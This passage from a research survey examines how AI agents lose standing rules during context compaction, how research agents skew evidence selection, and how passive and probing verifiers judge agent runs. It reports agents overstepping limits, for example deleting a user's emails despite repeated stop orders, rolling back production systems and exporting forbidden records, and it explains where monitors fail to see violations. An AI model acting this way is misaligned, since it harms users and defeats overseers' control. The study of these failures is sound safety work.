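Hoy and colleagues then trained smaller models with two signals. The first rewarded both the agent's memory and its actions when it completed its task. The second came from a frozen copy of the original model, which read the full history and scored the agent's actions. Training gave more weight to actions to which the copy assigned a higher probability than the agent did. In a simulated online shop, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 33 percent success with the task reward alone and 87 percent with both signals. Its average memory shrank from 226 tokens before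 training to 60 afterwards. Neither signal rewards the agent for remembering information that only a monitor would need, though 60 tokens may be enough for the shopping task.

In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about whole books while holding at most 20,000 tokens in context. Each time the context reset, the agent lost whatever it hadn't written in a note. Training directly rewarded valid notes, along with correct answers and well-calibrated confidence. Valid notes had to be neither too rare nor too frequent, follow some new work and differ from one another. These tests didn't check whether a note contained the most important information, so a note about a safety rule would earn no more reward than any other valid note unless it helped with the answer.

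The training rewards in these systems don't penalize the agent for what a monitor observes, so they give it no incentive to hide evidence. They also don't reward it for keeping evidence that the task doesn't need.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, used an OpenClaw agent on her email. She asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well in a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

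The agent began deleting emails in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked it what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it kept deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails. Yue's account does not give the number of emails deleted.

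A lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why it kept going after new orders to stop. The incident also shows how a small trial can mislead. Goldman reported that Yue had used the test inbox for weeks, but if it was too small to trigger compaction, even months of success there would have been weak evidence of how the agent would behave in the real one.

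### How often a summary loses a rule

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with a simulated mailbox of 460 emails. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest deletions but not to act until told. After compaction, a scripted user encouraged the agent to continue but never approved a deletion. They ran the task up to compaction 20 times and continued each run five separate times, using a different phrase each time, for a total of 100 sessions.

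The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary lacked the rule (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it (8 percent). The sessions used only 20 different summaries, so these figures are less precise than those from 100 independent runs would be.

When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool. Loss of the rule was therefore a major cause of the deletions, but not the only one. The delete tool had no approval step of its own, so only the agent's compliance protected the emails.

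A broader test covered 15 rules, such as drafting emails without sending them or giving measurements in metric units. The researchers put one rule in the first user message of a long session and checked whether the summary still contained it. Across eight compaction methods and three kinds of session, the summaries kept 17 percent of the rules on average. Two of the methods did not use a language model to write the summary and kept almost none of the rules. The other six averaged about 23 percent.

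The table gives the share of rules kept by some of these methods, and by a separate rule extractor:

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a constraints heading | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a constraints heading | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
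| Separate rule extractor | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |

The rows for GPT-5.4-mini come from longer sessions and fewer trials, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Within each model, a heading for constraints helped with tool use and research but not with chat. The researchers built each chat session from about 128 separate conversations, which probably made it harder than most real chats.

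Summaries kept rules more often when the history was shorter or the rule came later in it. Repeating the rule also helped, though the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions. In real coding sessions, where the rules came from the original bug reports and feature requests, no method kept more than 28.6 percent of them.

Wang and colleagues also asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between a response that followed the rule and one that broke it. In the tool-use sessions, it chose the compliant response 46 percent of the time without the rule and 65 percent with the rule at the start of the full, uncompacted history. When the researchers put the rule right after a summary, compliance rose to about 98 percent. So even without compaction, the model often failed to follow a rule that was 100,000 tokens back in its context.

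The extractor addresses both problems. A small language model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting rule to a separate list, which the software appends to every summary. This raised average compliance across the three kinds of session from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent.

The conditions favored the extractor, though, because the rules began with "For the rest of this session" and the extractor's instructions are to record only rules that clearly persist beyond the current task. Yue's instruction concerned a single job, so the extractor might have skipped it. The extractor also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a company policy that the agent finds in a file.

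### What agents do once the rule is gone

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested rules of this kind, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Each session states a rule in an ordinary message, continues with harmless work and ends with a request that would break the rule. Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models and detected violations directly from the agent's tool calls.

With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the average violation rate was 30 percent, ranging from 0 for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a closer look at 81 compacted sessions, there were no violations in the 18 whose summary kept the rule. The violation rate was 40 percent in the 63 whose summary omitted it, close to the 47 percent rate at which models took the forbidden action when they had never received a rule.

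Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit. Violations of these rules rose from 0 to 50 percent. Violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting production data, rose by only 6 percentage points, since models often refuse requests to break them anyway. Chen points out that ordinary safety tests mostly cover the general norms, so they could miss the problem.

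The increase in violations also depended on where the rule was stored. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which compaction left intact. They rose by 50 points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 points when it was a memory entry and 33 points when it came from a tool.

Chen then swapped the models that wrote the summaries and the models that acted on them, using the five organisation-specific rules. Each violation rate comes from 15 sessions:

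| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The choice of summariser affected violations more than the choice of agent, but both made a substantial difference. Averaged over the three agents, the violation rate ranged from 9 percent with GLM's summaries to 60 percent with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the summaries, it ranged from 29 percent with Claude as the agent to 55 percent with DeepSeek. GLM had seemed the safest agent, but it broke the rule in 53 percent of sessions when it worked from a DeepSeek or Claude summary. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent is therefore too strong.

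Chen's remedy is to "pin" the rule. The software stores it outside the part of the history that compaction can change and reinserts it word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and cut violations to zero for all seven models. It also didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99 percent of permitted requests, compared with 90 percent when the rule was only in the full history. Pinning requires a rule that the software can extract and quote, so it can't protect an unstated understanding.

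Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, separated the effect of shortening the context from that of losing the rule. In one task, an operator asks an agent to prepare a rollback of a failed software release but not to carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check fails. The check fails, and a tool that would perform the rollback becomes available. The researchers then gave the agent a summary that contained the objective and either included or omitted the restriction. The same model asked the release owner for a decision when it had the restriction and rolled back the production system when it didn't.

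They repeated the comparison with five models and four tasks, for 100 runs per condition:

| What the agent received | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0% |
| Summary with the restrictions | 0% |
| Summary without the restrictions | 87% |

This is strong evidence that a shorter context is safe if it keeps the rule. The researchers removed the restrictions on purpose and chose tasks that had produced many violations before, so the 87 percent is not an estimate of how often compaction causes harm. Across a wider set of ten tasks, the figure was 62 percent.

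Losing a rule from its context leads an agent to break that rule only if the agent can take the forbidden action. In another experiment by Ying and colleagues, when the restrictions were omitted, agents violated them in 55 percent of 300 runs where the forbidden action was available and in none of 300 runs where it was unavailable. A delete tool that refused to run without the user's approval would therefore have protected the simulated mailbox even if the summary had omitted the rule. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) applies this idea to a robot arm. Tools outside the conversation store an obstacle's position and check the planned route before the arm moves, so safety doesn't depend on the agent remembering the obstacle.

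### Newer models and self-managed context

The experiments with unauthorised actions all used software-run compaction or summaries that the researchers controlled. For agents that manage their own context, the best evidence comes from Busch and colleagues, who tested newer models by planting facts and standing rules in long coding sessions. In ordinary sessions, six of the seven models followed the rules in more than 99 percent of replies. The seventh, Muse Wonder, followed them in 83 percent of replies with the context tools and 78 percent without them, so compaction did not cause its lower score. In harder sessions, the five models tested followed the rules in 80 to 99 percent of replies.

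These results are encouraging, but the rules were easier to preserve than Yue's. One rule required the agent to end every reply with a reference line. Each reply that followed it added an example to the recent context, which the agent could copy even if a summary had dropped the rule. A ban on deleting emails produces no such examples, because an agent that obeys it doesn't delete anything.

### What an outside monitor would keep

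All these experiments measured whether the agent remembered or obeyed, not how well a separate monitor detected violations. A monitor that reads the full log still has the user's rule and every call to the delete tool. In the mailbox experiment, a few lines of code that blocked deletions until the user approved them would have stopped all 30 violations.

A monitor that shares the agent's active context is much less likely to notice a lost rule. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary omitted the rule and restated the job as deleting promotional emails and spam. A monitor reading that summary would have had good reason to approve the deletions. The agent's own commentary might not reveal the loss either. Ying and colleagues found that agents kept writing confident, on-task status messages after losing a restriction, with no sign that anything was missing.

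The full log can be very long, reaching about 1.5 million tokens of raw history in Busch and colleagues' longest sessions. A language model that reads such a log may overlook a rule near the beginning, as gpt-oss-120b did. If the monitor's software shortens the log first, the monitor can lose the rule in the same way as the agent. A list of extracted rules would help the monitor too, since it could check each action against a few lines of text and search the log only when it needed more detail.

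## Research agents that choose which documents and tools to consult

Compaction can remove evidence that an agent has already read. A research agent, which searches for documents and writes a report with citations, can also leave evidence unread, in which case even the full log doesn't contain it.

Suppose ten studies have tested a drug, and five found a benefit and five found none. An agent opens three of the favourable ones and reports that the drug works, citing all three. The standard score for checking citations is citation recall, which *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of claims that their cited sources support. This report would score 100 percent, because the check uses only the cited studies and not the seven that the agent left unopened.

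Hirsch and colleagues built a finer test for systems in which several agents pass information along. It checks each agent's output against that agent's own inputs to find where an error entered. In NVIDIA's AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors in final reports arose in the agent that assembles the report. Locating errors this way helps developers fix citations, but the test doesn't assess the inputs themselves, so a one-sided set of documents doesn't count as an error.

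A stricter check compares claims with the wider literature. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists did this for reports on their own fields. Excluding errors the researchers had planted, 27 percent of the claims in the test set were unsupported. The team had deliberately sampled important and risky claims, so the share across whole reports may be lower. Such checks are hard even for specialists, who, working alone, correctly judged only 60.8 percent of a hidden set of claims with known answers. Their accuracy rose to 90.9 percent after three rounds of reviewing AI checkers' verdicts.

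Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put debate questions to several commercial systems and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. They found that 54.7 percent of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 94.8 percent of those from Microsoft's Copilot. The figures are for 2025 systems and don't show whether the search or the writing caused the one-sidedness.

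### How an early finding steers the search

An agent that happens to read a document supporting a claim first may search for similar documents, open more results that support the claim, and stop before it finds any evidence against it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, describe this loop as the source of the problem. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) likewise treats confirmation bias in exploring agents as a fault in how they select evidence rather than how they interpret it.

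The best measurements of the separate steps come from Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They wrote 1,000 small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that agents could not answer from memory. Each agent could search a collection and open documents, up to a fixed number of steps. In one experiment, the user sometimes offered a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The table gives the change, in percentage points, compared with runs in which the user offered no answer:

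| Model | Search returned counter-evidence | Agent opened counter-evidence | Agent answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −55.5 | −55.0 | −43.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −9.5 | −32.5 | −34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | −1.5 | −21.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna often missed the counter-evidence because it tended to search for the suggested name, and the keyword search returned documents containing that name. This result may reflect word matching as much as a preference for confirming evidence. Qwen3-Next usually had the counter-evidence in its search results but opened it less often. GLM-5 opened it about as often as before but still answered wrongly more often. The counter-evidence would therefore usually be in GLM-5's log for a monitor to read, but would often be missing from Luna's. Claude Opus 5 and two Claude Sonnet models showed no detectable effect.

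The order of search results can also affect which answer an agent adopts. Xiao and Yu swapped two documents on the first results page, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. In nine of the ten models, putting the document that supported the wrong answer first clearly increased adoption of that answer, by 7.6 to 66 points. When the agents received all the evidence in full at the start, only one model showed a clear effect of order. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that much of the harm comes from having to choose what to open. Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs in which it opened the document supporting the right answer, and in 43 percent of the 142 runs in which it didn't open that document.

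An agent's earlier unsuccessful searches can make it less likely to change direction. Qwen3-Next moved to a productive line of search in 23.5 percent of runs when its history contained ten steps of dead-end searching, compared with 87 percent when the history was equally long but neutral. The effect was much smaller in the other models.

An agent also decides when to stop searching. In the hard shopping tasks of *CAVEAT* (2026), all 50 failed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol ended on the first of 88 pages of results. The agent bought an acceptable product and never reached the best one. In *DRNoise* (2026), GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per question, but only 4.5 after the researchers added a single document that explicitly stated a wrong answer. The share of runs that retrieved a complete chain of records leading to the right answer fell from 45 to 16 percent. The agent failed to retrieve true records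 that were still available, though the added document was false, so this isn't a case of evidence starvation alone.

Requiring an agent to stop once it has enough evidence does not ensure that the evidence is balanced. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, define good evidence as clear and sufficient to address the question, and score agents on whether they answer exactly when they have it. The three favourable drug studies could meet that definition. Agents may also ignore their own assessments. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small models that could see their step budget tended to answer on the last step allowed, whatever they had concluded about the evidence.

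Instructing models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis helps some of them. With this instruction, Qwen3-Next opened counter-evidence 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. MiniMax M2.5 opened it 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

### Estimating what the unopened documents would add

Xiao and colleagues tried to estimate what all the available documents would have supported, using only the documents an agent opened. They begin with a candidate pool, a list of N documents fixed before the search. Each document has a score Y between −1 and 1 that shows which side it supports and how strongly. The target is the unweighted average score over the whole pool. The obvious estimate is the average over the documents the agent opened, which they call the Opened Mean.

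Suppose a pool contains two supporting documents that score +1 and two opposing documents that score −1, so the target is 0. The agent opens one document, picking each supporting document with probability 0.4 and each opposing one with probability 0.1. On average the Opened Mean is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is far too favourable.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by dividing each opened document's score by N × p, where N is the number of documents and p is the probability that the agent would select that one. A supporting document then contributes 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 and an opposing one contributes −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5. The average over searches is 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, which is correct. Any single search, however, gives either 0.625 or −2.5, and −2.5 is outside the scale.

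To reduce this variation, Xiao and colleagues first predict every document's score from features that are available before the search. They then use the opened documents only to correct the predictions:

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Y − m) / (N p s)

Here m is the predicted score of an opened document, m̄ is the average prediction over the whole pool, K is the maximum number of rounds, and s is the probability that a search reaches the round in which the document was opened. If only a quarter of searches reach the third round, a document opened in that round counts four times, to make up for the searches that stopped earlier.

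If the predictions in the example were 0.8 and −0.8, the two possible estimates would be 0.125 and −0.5, still averaging 0. The formula is right on average even when the predictions are poor. In any round, the agent selects a given document with probability p, and a selected document contributes its prediction error divided by Np, so its expected contribution is its error divided by N. The expected contributions of all documents in the pool add up to the average prediction error, which is the amount by which m̄ is off.

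The method's full name is Causal Evidence Selection Correction, or CESS. In its main versions, the last step moves the estimate roughly halfway back toward m̄ and keeps it between −1 and 1. This makes results from short searches steadier, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

### Why every document needs some chance of selection

The argument holds only if every p and every s is above zero, a condition statisticians call overlap. If the agent in the example picks each supporting document with probability 0.5 and never picks an opposing one, the weighted score is always 1/(4 × 0.5) = 0.5, whether the two unreachable documents score −1 or +1. Other weights would not help, since weights only rescale the scores of documents the agent opened. In the terms used earlier for monitors, two pools that differ only in documents the agent can never open produce traces with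 a total variation distance of zero.

What remains possible is an interval. Let ρ be the share of the pool that is unreachable. The lower end assumes that every unreachable document scores −1, and the upper end assumes that they all score +1. With 25 percent unreachable and an average of 0.6 among the rest:

- **Lowest possible pool average:** 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.20
- **Highest possible pool average:** 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.70

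So the pool as a whole still leans the same way as the reachable documents, though perhaps much less strongly. If more than 37.5 percent were unreachable, even the direction would be uncertain. The interval is always 2ρ wide, and searching further with the same policy doesn't narrow it. In a simulation where agents could reach only 3.6 percent of documents on average, Xiao and colleagues' intervals contained the true average in all 16,000 cases. That coverage is less impressive given that the intervals averaged about 1.93 wide on a scale 2 wide.

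Choosing some documents at random restores overlap. If the software picks one document in twenty uniformly at random from the pool of N documents, each document has a probability of at least 0.05/N, and no weight exceeds 20. As with a camera monitor's random looks, the drawback is that the agent reads some documents it would not have chosen.

The choice of tools raises the same issue, because two databases may return different evidence. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models groups of five tools that did the same job. Between 25 and 37 percent of the choices would have had to go to a different tool to make the distribution even. A tool's place in the list and how closely its description matched the request both affected the choice. To treat competing providers fairly, the researchers proposed filtering the list down to the relevant tools and then picking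 one uniformly at random. This also gives every tool that passes the filter a known chance of selection, although a tool that the filter wrongly drops still has no chance.

### How well the correction works

Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on 200 questions from MS2, a collection of medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies. Two language models each ran four-round searches. The researchers also connected CESS to a public agent, Open Deep Research, and had the agent investigate 36 debatable claims. The main analysis used the agent's first two selections. Each pool appeared once with supporting documents ranked first and once with opposing documents first. In the table, "error" is the average distance from the pool average, and "sensitivity" is how far an estimate moves when the ranking is reversed.

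| Estimate | Medical reviews: error | Medical reviews: sensitivity | Public agent: error | Public agent: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened Mean | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions only | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Weighted correction, no final pull | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with the Opened Mean, CESS cut the public agent's error by 60.1 percent and its sensitivity to ranking by 87.2 percent. On the medical reviews, it cut error by 9.2 percent and sensitivity to ranking by 39.4 percent.

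The public-agent result is weaker evidence for reweighting than it looks. Predictions made before the search, without opening any documents, already cut the error by 58 percent. Sensitivity fell from 0.149 to 0.075 because pulling an estimate halfway toward a fixed number necessarily halves its sensitivity. The medical reviews are stronger evidence for the combined method, because CESS had a lower error there than either the predictions or the opened documents alone.

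A ten-round experiment on debatable claims compared estimates with and without the selection probabilities, keeping everything else unchanged. Using the probabilities reduced sensitivity to the ranking from 0.435 to 0.161 but left the error almost the same, at 0.310 instead of 0.307. A crude rule, which moved the Opened Mean three-quarters of the way toward the average answer on other questions, had a lower error (0.243) but a higher sensitivity (0.239) than the estimate that used the probabilities. Xiao and colleagues also compared CESS with a simple shrinkage rule at equal error in 28 settings. CESS was less sensitive to the ranking in 10 settings, and the other 18 showed no clear difference.

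Much of the difficulty is that searches are short. After weighting, the public agent's first two selections carried about as much information as 1.7 equally weighted documents.

The method also requires more than most agents provide. Someone has to fix the pool in advance, and the log has to record each choice and its probability. To get these probabilities, Xiao and colleagues replaced the public agent's search tool with one that drew documents at random and gave each a chance of at least about 1 percent. In the ten-round experiment, the software turned the model's advice on stopping into a 75 or 10 percent chance and then drew at random. An agent that always opens the top result gives every other document a probability of zero, and on the open web nobody can list the pool. CESS therefore suits closed collections, such as a company's files or the trials in a registry, but the corrected answer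 will be one-sided if the collection is.

### Why a corrected answer doesn't measure the search

Suppose two agents search the four-document pool. One favours supporting documents and has an average Opened Mean of 0.6, while the other favours opposing documents and averages −0.6. The difference of 1.2 is caused by how they search. The correction removes this difference and brings both averages to 0, so agreement between the corrected answers isn't evidence that the agents searched in the same way.

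Xiao and colleagues prove in general that if an estimator recovers the same pool average under every search policy with overlap, the expected difference between two of its estimates is zero, whatever the policies did. Measuring a policy's effect therefore requires changing the policy and running the search again.

In 4,800 runs on the medical questions, either the agent or a uniform random draw chose the documents, and the search either stopped when the agent ended it or ran for ten rounds. The effect of the agent's document choices on the Opened Mean was fairly consistent across three repeats, but the effect of its stopping was not. Differences between CESS estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effect of its document choices, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24 for the two models. An operator who wants to know whether a new version of an agent searches more narrowly should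 therefore compare the documents the two versions open on the same questions, not their corrected conclusions.

### Do agents ask for the facts they lack?

A skewed search is a problem when an agent writes a report, but a missing fact can matter more when the agent acts on what it has read. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 pairs of office tasks. In one pair, a user asks the agent to pay a supplier $42,800. The two versions differ only in the approver's limit, which is $30,000 in one, so the payment is forbidden, and $50,000 in the other, so it is allowed.

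The researchers then removed selected facts, such as the limit, from the results of the agent's ordinary tools. Everything that remained was true, and repeating a request did not bring the facts back. In a further condition, the agent could also query an independent audit source that returned all the missing facts. The benchmark caused the gap, but the decision to consult the audit source was the agent's own sensing action.

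The middle columns of the table give the share of the 300 tasks in which the agent took a forbidden action at least once. The last two columns give the average share of runs on forbidden tasks in which the agent asked the audit source and the average share in which it acted without asking.

| Model | All facts available | Facts missing | Facts missing, audit source available | Asked | Acted without asking |
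|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.0% | 45.7% | 9.3% | 91.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 3.0% | 21.0% | 3.0% | 83.4% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.7% | 65.0% | 19.7% | 81.3% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.0% | 53.7% | 20.3% | 73.6% | 5.8% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Flash | 28.0% | 86.0% | 55.3% | 49.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 5.3% | 33.3% | 15.3% | 48.4% | 7.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 59.3% | 88.0% | 76.0% | 43.2% | 38.0% |
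| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 62.7% | 88.3% | 71.0% | 22.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.3% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 16.3% | 72.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 75.7% | 88.3% | 87.7% | 1.7% | 74.7% |

The increase from the first column to the second somewhat overstates the effect of missing facts. Each agent had one run per forbidden task when all the facts were available but several when facts were missing, and a forbidden action in any one of them was enough to count the task. Averaged over tasks, GPT-6-Luna took a forbidden action in 7.9 percent of runs with facts missing and 3.0 percent with all the facts. Some of the weaker models broke the rules most of the time even with complete information, so missing evidence was not their main problem.

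The audit source reduced violations for all ten models, by 0.7 to 45.3 points. The models that gained least rarely used it. In one run, MiMo-V2.5-Flash received a request to export the records of three customers. It had permission to export only two of them, but the tool's reply omitted the list of permitted customers. The agent confirmed that the region and data fields were allowed, then exported all three customers' records without consulting the audit source.

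Asking wasn't always enough either. MiMo-V2.5-Pro asked in 43.2 percent of runs on forbidden tasks but went on to handle the task properly in only 16.2 percent. GPT-6-Luna seldom did anything forbidden, but it completed only 38.7 percent of permitted tasks when facts were missing, even with the audit source. In one case it confirmed that an invoice was unpaid, found that an earlier payment had been reversed, and still stopped to ask whose invoice it was. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best at the whole sequence, obtaining the facts, refusing the forbidden version and completing the permitted one in 58.4 percent of matched cases, compared with 30.5 percent for GPT-6-Luna.

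Zhang and colleagues tested only the small, fast versions of GPT-6 and Claude, so the larger models may do better. GPT-6-Luna used about 50% more tokens when it could consult the source.

The column headed "Asked" measures coverage for a monitor that reads only the agent's log, because the missing facts entered the log only when the agent asked for them. Instead of relying on the agent to ask, developers could have the payment software look up the limit before every transfer, or have a probing verifier query the audit source independently.

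## Judging an agent by its own record or by fresh checks

A passive verifier judges an agent only from the record of its run. A probing verifier first makes its own observations of the environment, so it can find facts that the agent never looked up. Researchers have compared the two on computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by receiving a screenshot at each step and responding with a click, a keystroke or a scroll. When the agent stops, a passive verifier reads the task, the list of actions and some or all of the screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

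Suppose a user asks an agent to export the March rows of a spreadsheet to a file called march.csv. The agent filters the sheet to show only March, exports it, and opens the folder, where march.csv now appears. The program exports either the visible rows or the whole year, depending on a setting the agent never opened. The screenshots are identical in both cases, so by the accuracy bound no passive verifier can tell the two cases apart better than chance. A probing verifier can open the file, where a single row from February would show that the agent failed.

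*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared passive and probing methods of judging an agent's runs on 361 desktop tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the agent and the verifier. People checked the outcomes. Six passive methods judged between 73.8 and 84.7 percent of runs correctly, and two probing methods reached 87.3 and 92.9 percent. The better one, VAGEN, starts with the evidence that is easiest to gather, the last screenshot and a summary of the actions, and looks back at earlier screenshots if it needs to. It runs commands or clicks through the live system only if the outcome is still unclear.

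### When the verdict is also the training reward

Developers also use these verdicts to train agents, so a wrong verdict can affect more than the run it misjudges. Training makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever behavior earned the verdict.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, work out the effect in a simple model. Let p be the share of runs that succeed, ρ the share of successes that the verifier accepts, and α the share of failures that it accepts. If each accepted run earns 1 point, the average reward is

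α + (ρ − α)p

The pressure to succeed is therefore proportional to ρ − α. With ρ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this margin is 0.8, and raising α to 0.5 cuts it to 0.4. A passive verifier accepts both versions of march.csv at the same rate, so the margin is zero and training does not reward the policy for checking the export setting. If checking takes steps the policy needs elsewhere, training may even teach it not to check.

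False acceptances do the most damage when the agent is weak. If a verifier accepts 90 percent of successful runs (ρ = 0.9) and 10 percent of failed ones (α = 0.1), an agent that succeeds in 5 percent of its runs is rewarded for 4.5 successes and 9.5 failures per hundred runs, so about two-thirds of the rewarded runs are failures. Li and colleagues therefore prefer a verifier that rejects some good runs if it also accepts fewer bad ones.

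### How VeriCUA decides what to check

A probing verifier has to decide what to look at and when it has seen enough. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a model to make these decisions. Their system has two parts, a judge that they trained and a probe that they left unchanged:

1. The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks, such as "march.csv contains only March rows".
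2. It marks each check as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If all are satisfied, the verdict is success. If any is violated, the verdict is failure. Either verdict ends the process.
3. Otherwise, the software sends the unresolved checks to the probe, a second model that operates the live system for up to 15 steps.
4. The probe returns an updated status for each check, with screenshots as evidence, and the judge decides again. It can request at most two rounds of probing.

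Because the probe stays the same, any improvement during training has to come from the judge. Its reward depends on whether the verdict was correct and whether it used the probe:

| Verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Still uncertain or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the judge's verdict would be right with probability c from the screenshots alone, and with probability a after probing. The average reward is then 1.7c − 0.7 for stopping and a − 0.3 for probing. Even if the verdict after probing were always right (a = 1), the judge would score higher by stopping whenever c is above about 82 percent. This is the value-of-information rule applied to the monitor's own sensing actions. The reward also treats accepting a failed run and rejecting a good one as equally bad. A judge that estimates an 85 percent chance of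 success therefore scores highest by accepting the run without probing, however much harm a failure would do.

The judge gets only one attempt per run during training. Reinforcement learning for agents often starts several attempts from the same state and compares their scores, but the judge starts from whatever state the agent left behind. Repeating the agent's actions may not reproduce that state, two states with identical screenshots can contain different unsaved edits, and the judge's first attempt may change the state before a second begins. Wang and colleagues instead compare each attempt with attempts on other runs in the same batch. If r is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the batch's mean and standard deviation, training makes the judge's output more or less likely in proportion to roughly (r − μ)/σ. A saved copy of the whole virtual machine can restore a final state, but Cui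 and colleagues note that such copies are slow to load and take up a lot of storage.

### Agreement with the true outcomes

Wang's team tested the verifiers on 614 recorded runs from a desktop, a mobile and a web benchmark. Scripts that inspect the state of the software supplied the true outcomes. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched them, where "4B" means a model with 4 billion parameters:

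| Verifier | Desktop | Mobile | Web | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best passive method, 4B | 71.5 | 73.0 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Prompted judge with probe, 4B | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 69.6 |
| Prompted judge with probe, GPT-5.4 | 81.9 | 64.0 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Trained judge with probe, 1B | 77.1 | 75.5 | 62.3 | 71.6 |
| Trained judge with probe, 4B | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 |

The other two passive methods averaged 62.5 and 63.2 percent with the 4B model. VAGEN averaged only 64.0 percent with the same model, so being allowed to probe did not guarantee improvement. The team trained the judge only on desktop tasks, but the training helped on all three benchmarks. It added just 1.3 points on the web tasks.

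Wang and colleagues conclude that checking strategy matters more than model size. The averages support this, but the desktop results are less clear. On desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 without training scored 8.2 points higher than the untrained 4B model and almost exactly matched the trained one. The trained 4B model's advantage on these tasks was that it used 57 percent fewer tokens for probing than GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt.

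The team kept only runs that ended the same way in all six repetitions, which made the comparison fair but excluded unstable final states. Cui and colleagues found that the desktop benchmark's scripts sometimes rejected correct work, for example because an agent had named a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg" instead of "Mount Hua.jpg". VAGEN's verdicts matched the scripts in 83.1 percent of runs and the human-checked outcomes in 92.9 percent, so agreement with scripts can considerably understate a verifier's accuracy.

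On the desktop tasks, the trained judge scored 74.1 percent without probing and 82.0 percent with up to two rounds of probing. Most of the gain came from the first round.

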